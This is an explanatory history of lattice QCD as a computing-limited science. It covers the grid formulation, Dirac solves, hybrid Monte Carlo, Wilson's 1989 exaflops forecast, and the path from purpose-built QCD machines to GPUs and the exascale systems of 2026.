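# Lattice QCD as a compute-bound science, 1974 to 2026

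## What lattice QCD calculates and where the computing time goes

Lattice QCD is a method for calculating the properties of particles made of quarks. It starts from quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the accepted theory of the strong force, and simulates that force on a finite grid of points that replaces continuous space and time. Kenneth Wilson proposed the grid formulation in 1974, and computer simulations followed from 1979. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) counts lattice researchers among the largest users of high-performance computing in fundamental science. Because the field's experiments are computer runs, its history is an unusually long record of how far a science can go on more computing and better algorithms alone, a question that now also arises for AI research carried out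 entirely in software.

### Why pencil and paper fail

Protons and neutrons are made of quarks, which come in six types, called flavours. The two lightest, up and down, make up ordinary matter. Each quark also carries one of three kinds of charge called colour, which is unrelated to visible colour. Gluons carry the strong force between colour charges, much as photons carry the electromagnetic force between electric charges.

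Nobody has isolated a quark. Quarks occur in colour-neutral combinations called hadrons, most of which are either mesons (a quark and an antiquark, such as the pion) or baryons (three quarks, such as the proton). DeTar and Gottlieb (2004), in *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Comes of Age*, describe an attempt to pull one quark out of a proton. Before the quark has moved much farther than the proton's radius, about 1 femtometre (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ metres), the work done is enough to create a new quark and antiquark. These combine with the original quarks to form a meson and a proton or neutron.

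This behaviour arises because gluons, unlike the electrically neutral photons of electromagnetism, carry colour themselves and so act on one another. As a result, the force weakens at short distances and grows at long ones. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) gives the coupling strength as 0.118 in collisions at 91 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit also used for mass). Below about 1 GeV, it rises to order one.

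The usual pencil-and-paper method is to write the answer as a series in powers of the coupling and keep the first few terms. In electromagnetism the coupling is 1/137, so each term is far smaller than the one before, and a few terms give a very accurate answer. The method also works for quarks at 91 GeV. When the coupling is near one, however, later terms are as large as earlier ones, and the first few terms do not give a reliable answer. This is the case for the proton, which has a mass of 0.938 GeV. The masses of its three quarks, only a few MeV (thousandths of a GeV) each, make up about one per cent of the total. The rest is energy of the quark and gluon fields, which cannot be calculated with the series.

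### The theory on a grid

A lattice calculation begins with a four-dimensional grid, with three dimensions for space and one for time. Neighbouring points, or sites, are separated by a distance *a*, the lattice spacing. The quark fields are defined on the sites, and the gluon field is defined on the links between neighbouring sites (Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025, *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics*). Each link holds a 3×3 matrix of complex numbers that determines how a quark's three colour components mix as it moves from one site to the next.

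Every arrangement of the gluon field has an action, a single number S. In Wilson's version one multiplies the four link matrices around each smallest square of the grid and adds up how far the products depart from the identity matrix:

S = β Σ [1 − ⅓ Re Tr(U₁U₂U₃†U₄†)], with β = 6/g²

Here g is the coupling and the sum runs over all the squares. The action is small for a smooth gluon field and increases as the field gets rougher.

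Quarks are harder to put on a grid. The obvious method produces sixteen copies of each quark, and every known fix has a drawback. Wilson's fix breaks a symmetry of the theory that matters for light quarks. The staggered formulation needs less computing but leaves four copies, so researchers have to remove the effect of the extra ones by other means. Domain-wall quarks largely restore the symmetry by adding a fictitious fifth dimension, which multiplies the computing required. Research groups have organised around these formulations, and a result is more credible when two different formulations agree on it.

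Quantum theory then requires a sum over all possible arrangements of the fields, called the path integral. In ordinary time, each arrangement has a weight exp(iS), a complex number of fixed magnitude, and the terms largely cancel. Briceño (2025), in *Introduction to Lattice Field Theory*, explains the standard remedy, which is to substitute an imaginary time, t → −iτ. The weight becomes exp(−S), which is positive and shrinks rapidly for fields that vary sharply from point to point. The sum then has the same mathematical form as one for a material in thermal equilibrium. The substitution preserves the masses of stable particles, but processes that unfold in real time, such as most collisions, can no longer be calculated directly.

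Physicists can carry out the quark part of the sum exactly, by hand. It leaves behind the determinant of a matrix M, the Dirac matrix, which describes a quark moving through a given gluon field U. The average value of any quantity O is then

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ dU O(U) det M(U) exp(−S(U))

where Z makes the weights add up to one. The determinant carries the effect of quark-antiquark pairs that appear and vanish in empty space. For about two decades most calculations dropped it to save computing time, a shortcut known as the quenched approximation.

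### Sampling the gluon field

The integral runs over every link of the grid at once, so ordinary rules of numerical integration do not apply. Lattice physicists instead generate random gluon fields, each with probability proportional to det M exp(−S), and average O over the sample. Each field is called a configuration, which Aarts and colleagues liken to a snapshot of the quantum fields over all of space-time. A collection of configurations is called an ensemble. The computer makes each configuration by altering the previous one, nearly always with an algorithm called hybrid Monte Carlo. The procedure needs a positive weight, so it fails for dense nuclear matter, where the determinant becomes complex.

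The determinant takes most of the computing time. DeGrand points out in *Lattice Gauge Theory for QCD* that it makes each link interact with all the others, however distant. Updating the field one link at a time would therefore take too much computation. Computing the determinant directly is also impractical, because the number of operations grows as the cube of the number of sites. A grid of ordinary size would require roughly 10²⁶ operations, or about three years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the algorithm would need a new value at every step.

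Programs get round this with auxiliary random fields whose weight involves the inverse of M. The task becomes the solution of a linear system,

M ψ = η

with a known source η and an unknown quark field ψ. This is the Dirac solve. M is sparse: Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier*, note that each row typically links a site to only 8 or 16 others. The solver never writes out an inverse. It starts from a guess, applies M, measures the remaining error, corrects the guess and repeats. For the classic solvers, the cost depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of M. The smallest is roughly the quark mass, so the cost of a solve rises in inverse proportion to that mass. Nature's up and down quarks are very light, and for most of the field's history they were too expensive to simulate directly.

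### Reading off a mass

With an ensemble in hand, the second stage of the work begins, which practitioners call measurement although no instrument is involved. To find the mass of a particle, they pick a combination of quark fields with the right charge and spin, insert it at time zero and remove it at a later time t. The average over the ensemble is a correlator, and it has the form

C(t) = A₀ exp(−E₀t) + A₁ exp(−E₁t) + …

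with one term for every state that the combination can create. The heavier states die away first. At large t only the lightest remains, and for a particle at rest its energy E₀ is its mass m. The rate of decay from one time step to the next gives that mass directly, as a·m = log[C(t)/C(t+a)]. On a grid with a spacing of 0.09 fm, a pion correlator falls by about 6 per cent per step and a proton correlator by about 35 per cent.

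For a pion, C(t) on a single configuration is a product of two quark propagators, each describing a quark's passage from the source to every other site. Each propagator requires twelve Dirac solves, one for each combination of three colours and four spin components. Protons require the same kind of propagator but are much harder to measure. Davies and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio of a proton correlator as exp[−(m_p − 3m_π/2)t], where m_p and m_π are the proton and pion masses. With the masses found in nature, extending the correlator by one femtometre at the same precision requires about 1,700 times as many samples.

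### What goes in, what comes out, and the three limits

The only free parameters of QCD are the coupling and the quark masses (Lüscher 2002, *Lattice QCD*). On a grid, choosing the coupling amounts to choosing the lattice spacing, but the computer returns pure numbers, so a measured quantity has to supply the unit. A common choice is the mass of the Omega baryon, 1,672 MeV. If a simulation returns a·m = 0.76 for this particle, where a is the spacing and m is the mass, the spacing must be 0.09 fm. The measured pion and kaon masses, among others, then fix the quark masses. Every other hadron mass is a prediction, and so are the decay rates of many hadrons, the force between two heavy quarks and the contribution of quarks to the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron.

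No single simulation gives the physical answer, because the grid is too coarse, the box is finite and the quark masses may be off. Each result has to pass through three limits:

- **Continuum limit.** Groups repeat the calculation at several lattice spacings, today usually between 0.04 and 0.1 fm, and extrapolate to zero. With most modern formulations the leading error shrinks roughly as a².
- **Large volume.** Pions can wrap around the box and disturb the result by an amount that falls off as exp(−m_πL), where L is the length of a side. The usual rule is m_πL of at least 4, which for a pion of natural mass means a box more than 5 fm wide.
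- **Physical point.** The simulated quark masses must equal those in nature, which gives a pion mass of about 135 MeV. Older work used heavier quarks and extrapolated. Many groups now simulate at or very near the physical values.

These demands conflict, because halving the spacing in a box of fixed size takes sixteen times as many sites. Davies and colleagues quote a scaling for hybrid Monte Carlo in which the work grows as the number of sites to the power 5/4. Halving the spacing therefore takes about 32 times the work, not counting any slowdown in the solves or the sampling on the finer grid.

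Lattice QCD results have two kinds of error, statistical and systematic. Statistical error comes from the finite number of configurations. If the configurations are independent, it falls as one over the square root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Systematic error comes from the lattice spacing, the volume, the quark masses and the choices made in fitting, and more configurations from the same ensemble do not remove it. Lüscher objected to the idea that numerical simulation is only a rough, qualitative tool, because on a given grid the results are exact up to statistical errors, and theory predicts how most of the remaining errors shrink. Lattice physicists can therefore usually estimate how much computing a more accurate result would take.

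### The size of one calculation

Davies and colleagues describe a grid of 64×64×64×128 points as typical of current work. The longest side is the time direction, and the grid has about 33.6 million points in total.

| Quantity | How it arises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 64 × 64 × 64 × 128 | 33.6 million |
| Links | 4 per site | 134 million |
| Variables in the integral | 8 per link | 1.07 billion |
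| One configuration in double precision | 18 real numbers of 8 bytes per link | 19 GB |
| Rows of the Dirac matrix | 3 colours × 4 spin components per site | 403 million |

A typical ensemble of a thousand configurations fills about 19 terabytes. In 2004, DeTar and Gottlieb counted a 28³×96 grid among the larger ones in use. It has 67 million integration variables, a sixteenth as many as the 64³×128 grid. The largest grids today, such as 144³×288, have about 26 times as many sites as the 64³×128 grid. Adding a fifth dimension also enlarges the Dirac matrix. *Simulating the weak death of the neutron in a femtoscale universe* (2018) lists as typical a 64³×96 grid with twelve layers in the fifth dimension, which gives a matrix of 3.6 billion rows.

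Dirac solves take up most of the computing time in both stages, but the stages differ in how easily they can be divided among machines. Generation is a chain in which each configuration depends on the last, so extra machines help only as far as they can share a single grid and exchange data across its internal borders quickly enough. Measurement is easier to divide because different configurations and sources can go to different machines. It also involves far more solves, with Boyle and colleagues describing many thousands of propagators per configuration. Generation used to take more computing time, but Davies and colleagues report that measurement now takes more in total, since groups share ensembles and compute more, and more complicated, quantities on each.

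A single solve now takes little time. Grebe (2026), in *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software*, ran a batch of solves on a 64³×128 grid, with a pion mass of about 170 MeV, in 93 seconds on one 64-core machine, excluding setup. The computing time goes into repeating the solves over thousands of sources, a thousand configurations and several ensembles with different spacings and volumes.

### Two meanings of "compute-bound"

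Davies and colleagues state that the availability of computing resources and the efficiency of algorithms limit practical calculations. This report calls such a field a compute-bound science because its pace depends mainly on how much computation it can do.

Computer engineers also use "compute-bound" to describe a processor whose arithmetic units are the bottleneck. A processor is memory-bound when those units sit idle waiting for data. Which one applies depends on how many operations a program performs for each byte it fetches. According to Grebe, current hardware can manage 10 to 30 operations per byte. Applying a common form of the Dirac matrix takes 1,920 operations per site and moves between 768 and 1,824 bytes, or 1 to 2.5 operations per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. *Maximizing the Bang Per Bit* (2023) treats this as well known and predicts that the gap between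 arithmetic and memory speed will widen on future machines. Solving for many sources at once raises the number of operations per byte, because the program can read the link matrices once for all of them. Grebe puts the best case for this step at about 10 operations per byte.

Progress in lattice QCD has been limited by computing power, but the processors it runs on have mostly been held back by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. Faster arithmetic alone therefore helps little. Faster memory helps, as do algorithms that do more with each number they fetch.

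## 1974 to 1989: first simulations and an early forecast

### Wilson's lattice

In June 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and separately David Politzer, published the discovery that the strong force weakens at short distances, a property known as asymptotic freedom. It made QCD the leading candidate for a theory of the strong force. Wilson recalled in *The Origins of Lattice Gauge Theory*, a talk for the thirtieth anniversary of his paper, that he was eager to start but lacked the skills for gauge theories (the family to which QCD belongs) in continuous space-time. Partly for that reason, he turned to a lattice, which he knew from statistical mechanics, and by that summer he had a working formulation. He had not been thinking about confinement, the fact that quarks never appear alone, and he spent months on the equations before he understood that they implied it. His paper, "Confinement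 of Quarks", reached the *Physical Review* in June 1974. Wilson later called the theory "a discovery waiting to happen", since Jan Smit and Alexander Polyakov had each worked it out independently.

The argument for confinement takes only a few lines, as shown by Ukawa (2015), in *Kenneth Wilson and lattice QCD*. Place a very heavy quark and antiquark a distance R apart, hold them there for a time T, and remove them. Their path is a rectangle in space-time. The product of the link matrices around that rectangle, the Wilson loop W, has an average that falls as exp(−E(R)T), where E(R) is the energy of the pair. When the coupling g is large, one can expand the average in powers of 1/g². The link matrices then fluctuate so wildly that nearly every term averages to zero. The first term to survive covers the rectangle with elementary squares of the grid, like tiles on a floor. Each tile contributes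 a factor 1/(3g²), and there are RT/a² of them:

⟨W⟩ ≈ 3 · (1/(3g²))^(RT/a²), which gives E(R) = σR with σ = ln(3g²)/a²

The energy grows in proportion to the distance, so no finite amount of energy can pull the pair apart. The constant σ is called the string tension.

This holds only at strong coupling, and on a grid the coupling sets the spacing. According to Ukawa, the expansion works at a spacing of about 0.5 fm, roughly half the radius of a proton. To describe real space-time, the spacing has to shrink towards zero, and the coupling shrinks with it. Along the way the theory might pass through a phase transition, as ice does when it melts, after which quarks would no longer be confined. Physicists had reason to worry, because the same argument confines electric charges at strong coupling, yet electrons are not confined in nature.

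### Creutz's simulations

The question stayed open for five years. Higher terms of the expansion were cumbersome, and nobody could extrapolate them reliably to small lattice spacings. Wilson blamed the field's slow growth after 1974 on limits in computing power and algorithms.

Progress came from random sampling, which statistical physicists had used since the 1950s. In 1979 Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi of Brookhaven National Laboratory used a Control Data 7600 computer to show that it also worked for gauge theories, according to Physics Today. They began with the simplest case, a four-dimensional grid on which each link holds only +1 or −1. This model had an abrupt phase transition of the kind that would have undermined Wilson's argument if QCD had one too.

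Creutz then moved to a theory with two colours instead of three. The program visited the links one at a time and replaced each with a new random matrix, drawn with the correct probability given its surroundings. Without quarks, this takes little computation because the choice depends only on the six squares that contain the link.

Asymptotic freedom supplied a prediction to test. For a theory with N colours and no quarks, the spacing should depend on the coupling, to leading order, as

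a ∝ exp(−1/(2b₀g²)), with b₀ = 11N/(48π²)

With two colours, lowering the coupling g² from 2 to 1.6 should shrink the lattice spacing a by a factor of nearly four. The string tension σ is fixed, so if confinement survives at small spacings, the dimensionless quantity σa² must fall as exp(−1/(b₀g²)). Creutz measured σa² at a range of couplings and found that it followed this law towards weak coupling. *Lattice QCD and the Balkan physicists contribution* (2015) credits him with the same result for three colours.

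So the force that holds quarks together at long distances and the weaker force between them at short distances seemed to belong to a single phase of one theory. The evidence was numerical, and Ukawa noted in 2015 that a rigorous proof was still lacking, though later and much finer simulations had supported the same conclusion.

The result also changed what theorists thought computers were for. Creutz wrote in *Physics Today* in 1983 that theorists had traditionally considered any problem that needed a computer beneath them.

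### The first hadron masses

In 1981 two groups calculated hadron masses directly from quarks and gluons. Both extracted the masses from the decay of correlators, a method still in use. Herbert Hamber and Giorgio Parisi worked with the three colours of real QCD on a grid of 6³×12 points. Donald Weingarten used a larger grid of 12⁴ points, but simplified the theory to two colours and restricted the link matrices to a set of 120. A program can store such a matrix as a whole number and multiply two of them by looking up the product in a table.

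These calculations were tiny. Hamber and Parisi's grid had 2,592 sites, about a thirteen-thousandth of the 64³×128 grid typical today. Even at a spacing of 0.2 fm, coarser than almost anyone would now accept, six sites span 1.2 fm, less than the diameter of a proton. Samples were small too. In *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), a founder of the MILC collaboration, a long-running American lattice group, recalls that the group had so few configurations in its early runs that members joked about knowing each one by name. A visit by Weingarten had led to those runs, which used a 6²×12×18 grid, and Creutz had sent the group a printed copy of his code.

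None of this could test QCD to within a few per cent. Ukawa judges that the 1981 work demonstrated feasibility. That was a considerable step, because until then quantum field theory could handle only weakly bound systems such as the hydrogen atom.

### Why dynamical quarks cost so much more

Hamber and Parisi avoided most of the computation by using the quenched approximation, which omits the determinant. A simulation with dynamical quarks keeps the determinant and requires much more computation. A virtual quark can travel along any closed path on the grid before it disappears, and the determinant adds up the effects of all these paths. Changing one link changes the contribution of every path through it, including paths that cross the whole grid. Long paths matter more for lighter quarks.

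Including the determinant drastically increases the amount of computing. In *The Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm for Quantum Chromodynamics*, Lippert compares the work needed to update every link once on a grid with V variables. The work grows in proportion to V without the determinant but as V⁴ with it, because the simplest method computes a new determinant, which takes on the order of V³ operations, for each of roughly V links. On Hamber and Parisi's small grid, the Dirac matrix has 31,104 rows, and one pass over the 10,368 links would take about 3×10¹⁷ operations. A computer doing 10 billion operations a second, a speed that only the fastest machines reached at the end of the 1980s, would need about a year for that single pass, and a useful sample takes thousands of passes.

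Faster machines were not going to close a gap like that, and much of the field's ingenuity in the 1980s went into the exponent. Lippert lists the main attempts:

| Year | Method | Work per pass | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Metropolis, with a new determinant for each link | V⁴ | Yes |
| 1981 | Pseudofermions (Fucito and others) | V² | No |
| 1981 | Gaussian representation (Petcher and Weingarten) | V² | Yes |
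| 1981 | Langevin (Parisi and Wu) | V | No |
| 1982 | Microcanonical (Polonyi and others) | V | No |
| 1985 | Hybrid molecular dynamics (Duane) | V | No |
| 1987 | Hybrid Monte Carlo (Duane and others) | V | Yes |

An "exact" method here samples configurations with the correct probabilities, apart from statistical error. The inexact methods advance the fields in small steps, whose finite size biases the result. Lippert also cautions that two methods whose work grows as V can still differ enormously in running time.

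### Hybrid Monte Carlo, step by step

Simon Duane and three colleagues combined several of these ideas in 1987. Their algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, begins by replacing the determinant with an average over an auxiliary field φ. For two quarks of equal mass, a good approximation for up and down, the weight contains the determinant squared, and

(det M)² = det(M†M) ∝ ∫ dφ exp(−φ†(M†M)⁻¹φ)

The field φ, called a pseudofermion field, stands in for the quarks but consists of ordinary complex numbers, which a computer can store.

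The next idea comes from molecular simulation. The program treats the link matrices like particle positions and moves them through a fictitious time τ, which is separate from the grid's time direction. One update runs as follows.

1. The program gives every link a random momentum P, a 3×3 matrix built from eight Gaussian random numbers. The links now have a fictitious total energy, H = ½ Σ Tr P² + S(U) + φ†(M†M)⁻¹φ.
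2. It draws a field η of Gaussian random numbers and sets φ = M†η. This gives φ exactly the right distribution, and needs only a multiplication by the matrix. The field φ then stays fixed until the update is over.
3. It moves all the links together along a trajectory, following Newton-like equations. Momenta change the links, and forces change the momenta. The force from the quarks depends on (M†M)⁻¹φ, so the program has to carry out a fresh Dirac solve at every step. A trajectory of fifty steps means at least fifty solves to produce one candidate configuration.
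4. It compares the energy at the end of the trajectory with the energy at the start. If the energy has risen by ΔH, it accepts the new configuration with probability exp(−ΔH), and if the energy has fallen it always accepts. After a rejection it returns to the old configuration and counts that one again.

Motion under the equations conserves H, so a trajectory can end far from where it began and still pass the test. If a program instead changed every link at random, the new configuration would almost always be far less probable than the old one, and the test would reject it. All the links move at once along a trajectory, so each solve is used to update all of them.

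Step 4 is needed only because the integration steps are finite, which makes H drift a little. An increase of 0.2 in H leaves an 82 per cent chance of acceptance, while an increase of 5 leaves less than 1 per cent. This test removes the bias from the finite steps completely, provided that the integration scheme is reversible and preserves volume in the space of links and momenta. A poor choice of step size therefore wastes computing time but does not bias the result. Duane's method of 1985 lacked this test. The random momenta drawn at the start of each update keep the system from staying at one fixed energy.

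Simulating light quarks still took a lot of computation with Hybrid Monte Carlo, because they need smaller steps along the trajectory as well as longer solves. Together, these effects quadruple the work when the quark mass is halved, according to the traditional rule Gottlieb quotes in *Cost of dynamical quark simulations with improved staggered quarks*. About ten years after the algorithm was invented, Lippert still described simulations with dynamical quarks as being in their infancy.

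### The forecast of 1989

Wilson had left the field by then. He dated the end of his lattice research to around 1985. Weiss reports in *Science News* that Wilson said farewell publicly at a physics meeting in 1986, where he complained that the approach was not worth pursuing with the computing power available.

His best-known forecast dates from the 1989 lattice symposium on Capri. He said the field would need "both a 10⁸ increase in computing power AND spectacular algorithmic advances" before any useful interaction with experiment could begin. Jansen (2008) quotes this from the proceedings in *Lattice QCD: a critical status report*, and puts the computing power available in 1989 at 10 to 100 gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations a second). Increasing that by a factor of 10⁸ gives at least an exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second.

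Jansen quotes the conclusion without the reasoning, so the basis for the number remains unclear. The two conditions match the two obstacles that Wilson later named when he explained the slow start after 1974. Ordinary scaling rules also easily produce a factor of this size. Suppose a group wanted quarks ten times lighter, a spacing four times finer, a box twice as wide and statistical errors ten times smaller. With hybrid Monte Carlo, those improvements would multiply the work by about 100, 1,000, 32 and 100 respectively, or roughly 3×10⁸ in total. This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Wilson's estimate, but it shows that a forecast in 1989 could be this pessimistic without exaggeration.

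*Teraflops For Europe*, a 1991 Europhysics News article in favour of building faster machines, also described the field as "orders of magnitude" short of the computing it needed for physical answers from QCD. Wilson's forecast overestimated the computing power required. By Jansen's account, realistic simulations were running in 2008 on a few hundred teraflops, thousands of times less than an exaflops.

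People inside the field made the opposite mistake and underestimated the work. Steven Gottlieb started his first Monte Carlo calculation around 1981, when he was used to pencil-and-paper projects that took a few months at most. At a conference in Berlin in 2001, he presented new estimates of the computing required and warned that the past twenty years of his life were "evidence of my inability to estimate the time and effort necessary" to calculate the hadron masses. In January 2025, he told an audience at an American supercomputing centre that his group still had jobs to run (Gottlieb, 2025, *Lattice QCD at NERSC by the MILC & Fermilab Lattice Collaborations*).

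## 1983 to 2026: from purpose-built machines to graphics processors

In 1993 a group at Columbia University wanted a computer that could do 10¹² operations a second, or one teraflops. A commercial machine that fast would have cost about $100 million, as Mawhinney recalls in *The 1 Teraflops QCDSP computer*. The group estimated that it could build one from $3 million in parts, and by 1998 it had two machines that together reached that speed. Groups in Italy and Japan also chose purpose-built machines. From the mid-1980s until about 2005, computers that physicists had designed for lattice QCD ran many of the field's most demanding calculations.

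### Why physicists could build their own

A lattice QCD program does nearly the same thing at every point of the grid, which makes the work easy to divide among processors (Wettig 2005, *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations*). The grid splits into identical blocks with simple boundaries, and every processor exchanges data in the same predictable pattern. In one of Wettig's examples, a grid of 32³×64 points is divided among 8,192 processors, so each processor holds a block of 4⁴, or 256, points. On average, three quarters of the neighbours that the Dirac matrix links to a point are in the same processor's memory, and the rest are in the memory of adjacent processors.

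Such a machine therefore needs few long-distance connections. Direct wires between neighbours are cheap, and Mawhinney points out that data sent over them needs no routing information, so a transfer starts almost at once. The short delay matters because the program sends many small messages.

Most of the running time also goes into one small piece of code, or kernel, which multiplies a 3×3 complex matrix by a vector of three complex numbers. A programmer can tune this kernel by hand, and because the order of the data never changes, the hardware can fetch numbers before the processor needs them. Iwasaki adds a cultural reason in *The CP-PACS Project and Lattice QCD Results*, which is that high-energy physicists were used to building their own equipment and thought of a parallel computer as an accelerator for simulations.

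### The first machines

Columbia's first machine, finished in 1985, had 16 processors and a peak speed of 0.25 gigaflops. It calculated with 22-bit numbers, far less precise than the 64-bit numbers that later became standard. By 1989 the group had a machine with 256 processors and a peak of 16 gigaflops. Each processor combined an Intel 80286 with separate arithmetic chips, according to Iwasaki's *Computers for Lattice Field Theories*. IBM's GF11 followed in 1991 with 566 processors and a central switch. Around 1991, parallel computers overtook vector supercomputers in peak speed, and Iwasaki credits the lattice machines with an important part in the change.

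Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics began its APE series in the mid-1980s. The first APE used off-the-shelf electronics, but its successors had custom chips. The arithmetic chip of the third generation, APEmille, could complete a×b+c for complex numbers, the operation the kernel repeats, in every clock cycle. *The apeNEXT project* (Bodin, Boucaud and colleagues) gives the combined speed of all machines in each generation as 1.5 gigaflops for APE (1988), 250 for APE100 (1993) and 2,000 for APEmille (1999). It describes APE100 as the leading workhorse of the European lattice community from the mid-1990s.

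At the University of Tsukuba, 18 physicists and 15 computer scientists worked with Hitachi on CP-PACS, which they completed in 1996 on a budget of about 2.2 billion yen. They started from a commercial processor design that was known to slow to around 15 per cent of peak speed once the data no longer fitted in its cache, a small on-chip memory. The team gave it 128 registers, the slots that hold numbers during a calculation, instead of the usual 32, so that a program could load the numbers for later steps while it worked on the current ones. The solver ran at about half of peak speed. In November 1996, CP-PACS ranked first on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers.

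### From signal processors to Blue Gene

Columbia's next machine, QCDSP, got the cheapest arithmetic available by using digital signal processors, chips found in modems, stereos and mobile phones. Each ran at only 50 megaflops (millions of operations a second) and could fetch one number from memory per cycle, although the kernel needed two. The designers kept the vector in on-chip memory and added a custom chip that fetched the 18 real numbers of the matrix in advance. The multiplication then ran at more than 40 per cent of peak. A complete node, with processor, memory and network chip, was the size of a credit card and cost $68 in 1997.

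Because each node had its own links, the design worked at almost any size. The group's 1997 status report, *QCDSP*, lists a 3.2-gigaflops machine for $10,000 and a planned 614-gigaflops machine for $1.8 million, each about $3,000 per gigaflops of peak speed. The larger one won a Gordon Bell Prize for cost performance in 1998.

Columbia, IBM, the British UKQCD collaboration and the RIKEN research centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory developed QCDOC ("QCD on a chip"), which put a PowerPC processor, 4 megabytes of memory and the network controller on a single chip. *Status of the QCDOC project* set out the plan in 2001, with targets of $1 per sustained megaflops and a combined peak of 40 teraflops by the end of 2003. The group came close to both targets, but later than planned. Wettig's list of installations in mid-2005 adds up to about 36 teraflops, at roughly $1.10 per sustained megaflops.

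IBM was developing its Blue Gene/L supercomputer in the same years. Its chip had two processor cores of the type QCDOC used singly, the same 4 megabytes of on-chip memory and a similar network of direct links. Wettig, a physicist speaking at a lattice conference, describes Blue Gene/L as influenced by QCDOC and its predecessor. The American planning document *The Frontiers of Nuclear Science, A Long Range Plan* (2008) goes further and states that IBM adopted QCDOC's solutions to key design problems. A lattice physicist might be expected to stress the connection, and the planning document argued for public funding, but the similar hardware supports the basic claim. In *The BlueGene/L Supercomputer*, IBM's own team compared the two chips and expected QCD to run well on its machine.

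In June 2004 a 1,024-node Blue Gene/L prototype ran lattice QCD for eight hours at more than one teraflops, the first QCD simulation to sustain that speed, as Bhanot, Chen and colleagues report in *QCD on the BlueGene/L Supercomputer*. A year later, Blue Gene/L machines held the top two places on the TOP500 list. Lattice programs also helped engineers at Argonne National Laboratory find faults in newly delivered Blue Gene racks, according to *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale* (2019).

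The table gives peak speed (the speed if every arithmetic unit were always busy) and the sustained speed of real QCD programs. Most of the sustained speeds and prices up to 1999 come from Christ's *Computers for Lattice QCD*, and those for 2005 come from Wettig. A dash means these sources give no price.

| Machine | Year | Peak (gigaflops) | Sustained (gigaflops) | Price per sustained megaflops |
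|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, 256 processors | 1989 | 16 | 7 | – |
| GF11 | 1991 | 11 | 5 | – |
| APE100, 128-processor unit | 1992 | 6 | 2.5–3 | – |
| CP-PACS | 1996 | 614 | about 300 | $73 |
| QCDSP at Brookhaven | 1998 | 614 | 180 | $10 |
| APEmille, 2,048 processors (projected) | 1999 | 1,000 | 500 | $5 |
| QCDOC, 12 racks | 2005 | 10,000 | about 4,000 | $1.10 |
| apeNEXT, one rack (expected) | 2005 | 660 | about 330 | €1.20 |
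| PC cluster at Jefferson Lab | 2005 | 2,200 | 650 (32-bit) | $1.10 (32-bit), $2.20 (64-bit) |

The prices overstate the gap between CP-PACS and QCDSP. Christ's price for CP-PACS divides the whole project's budget by the machine's speed, while the price for QCDSP covers one machine and its assembly. CP-PACS also worked with 64-bit numbers and QCDSP with 32-bit ones. Between CP-PACS and QCDOC, which both used 64 bits, the price per unit of speed fell about 66-fold in nine years, equivalent to halving every eighteen months.

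### Why custom chips ended

Wettig estimated that designing a large chip cost a few million dollars, before production. A lattice machine needed only a few tens of thousands of chips. If a $3 million design were spread over 30,000 chips, it would cost $100 per chip, at a time when a QCDOC node cost about $360 in total. Manufacturers of PC processors could spread the same expense over far more chips. A mistake could also force a small project to pay for a second version. By 2008, when Ishikawa reviewed the field in *Recent algorithm and machine developments for lattice QCD*, rising chip costs had made it difficult to build dedicated machines from the processor up.

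The QPACE project, then under development, was a compromise that combined a commercial processor with a custom network card. The processor was a newer version of the Cell chip that IBM, Sony and Toshiba had developed for the PlayStation 3. The target was 200 teraflops.

Other groups connected ordinary PCs. Christ describes a 32-PC cluster at Indiana University that cost $25,000 in 1998. On a block of 4⁴ points, one PC working alone reached 118 megaflops, but each PC in the full cluster reached only 9 because the processors spent most of their time waiting for the network. With blocks of 14⁴ points, each reached 44. The price per sustained megaflops was therefore $87 with the smaller blocks and $18 with the larger ones. Clusters were good value for measurement, but Christ expected that generating ensembles would still require purpose-built machines.

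Better networks narrowed the gap between PC clusters and custom machines. In 2002 *Better than $1/Mflops sustained* claimed that a PC-based machine cost less than a dollar per megaflops of sustained performance. By 2005 Wettig found that clusters matched the custom machines on price if 32-bit numbers were enough, though QCDOC and apeNEXT still led for the largest single calculations.

### Lattice QCD as a video game

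In 2006 Egri, Fodor and colleagues showed in "Lattice QCD as a video game" that a graphics processor (GPU) could run lattice QCD calculations. GPUs were then sold mainly to gamers, and the group had to write its program using OpenGL, a programming interface for drawing images. NVIDIA soon released CUDA, which let programmers use its GPUs through a language close to C.

Graphics cards were attractive for their memory speed as well as their arithmetic. A card has to move data quickly to redraw a scene in real time, and Ishikawa gives its memory bandwidth as about 100 gigabytes a second, against 16 for a PC of the time. In 2008 one new card ran a Dirac solver at about 80 gigaflops with 32-bit numbers. A decade earlier, Columbia's QCDSP had sustained 120 gigaflops with 8,192 processors.

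Physicists at Boston University began the QUDA library in the same year. One of them was Claudio Rebbi, who had taken part in the first gauge-theory simulations in 1979. A lattice program can use QUDA for its Dirac solves with little change to the rest of its code. The library's founding paper, published in 2010, described mixed-precision solvers. These do most of their iterations with shorter, less precise numbers, then compute the remaining error in higher precision and correct for it. Shorter numbers mean less data to fetch, so the solver runs faster without losing accuracy in the final answer.

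QUDA now runs on GPUs from AMD and Intel as well as NVIDIA. Gottlieb notes that two of its main early developers, Kate Clark and Ron Babich, have moved to NVIDIA.

### The shared machines of 2026

Large calculations today run on national and international supercomputers that serve many sciences. In the United States these include Perlmutter (NVIDIA GPUs) and the exascale machines Frontier (AMD GPUs) and Aurora (Intel GPUs). Exascale means at least one exaflops, the speed implied by Wilson's 1989 forecast. European groups use LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. Smaller clusters at Fermilab and Brookhaven serve only American lattice groups.

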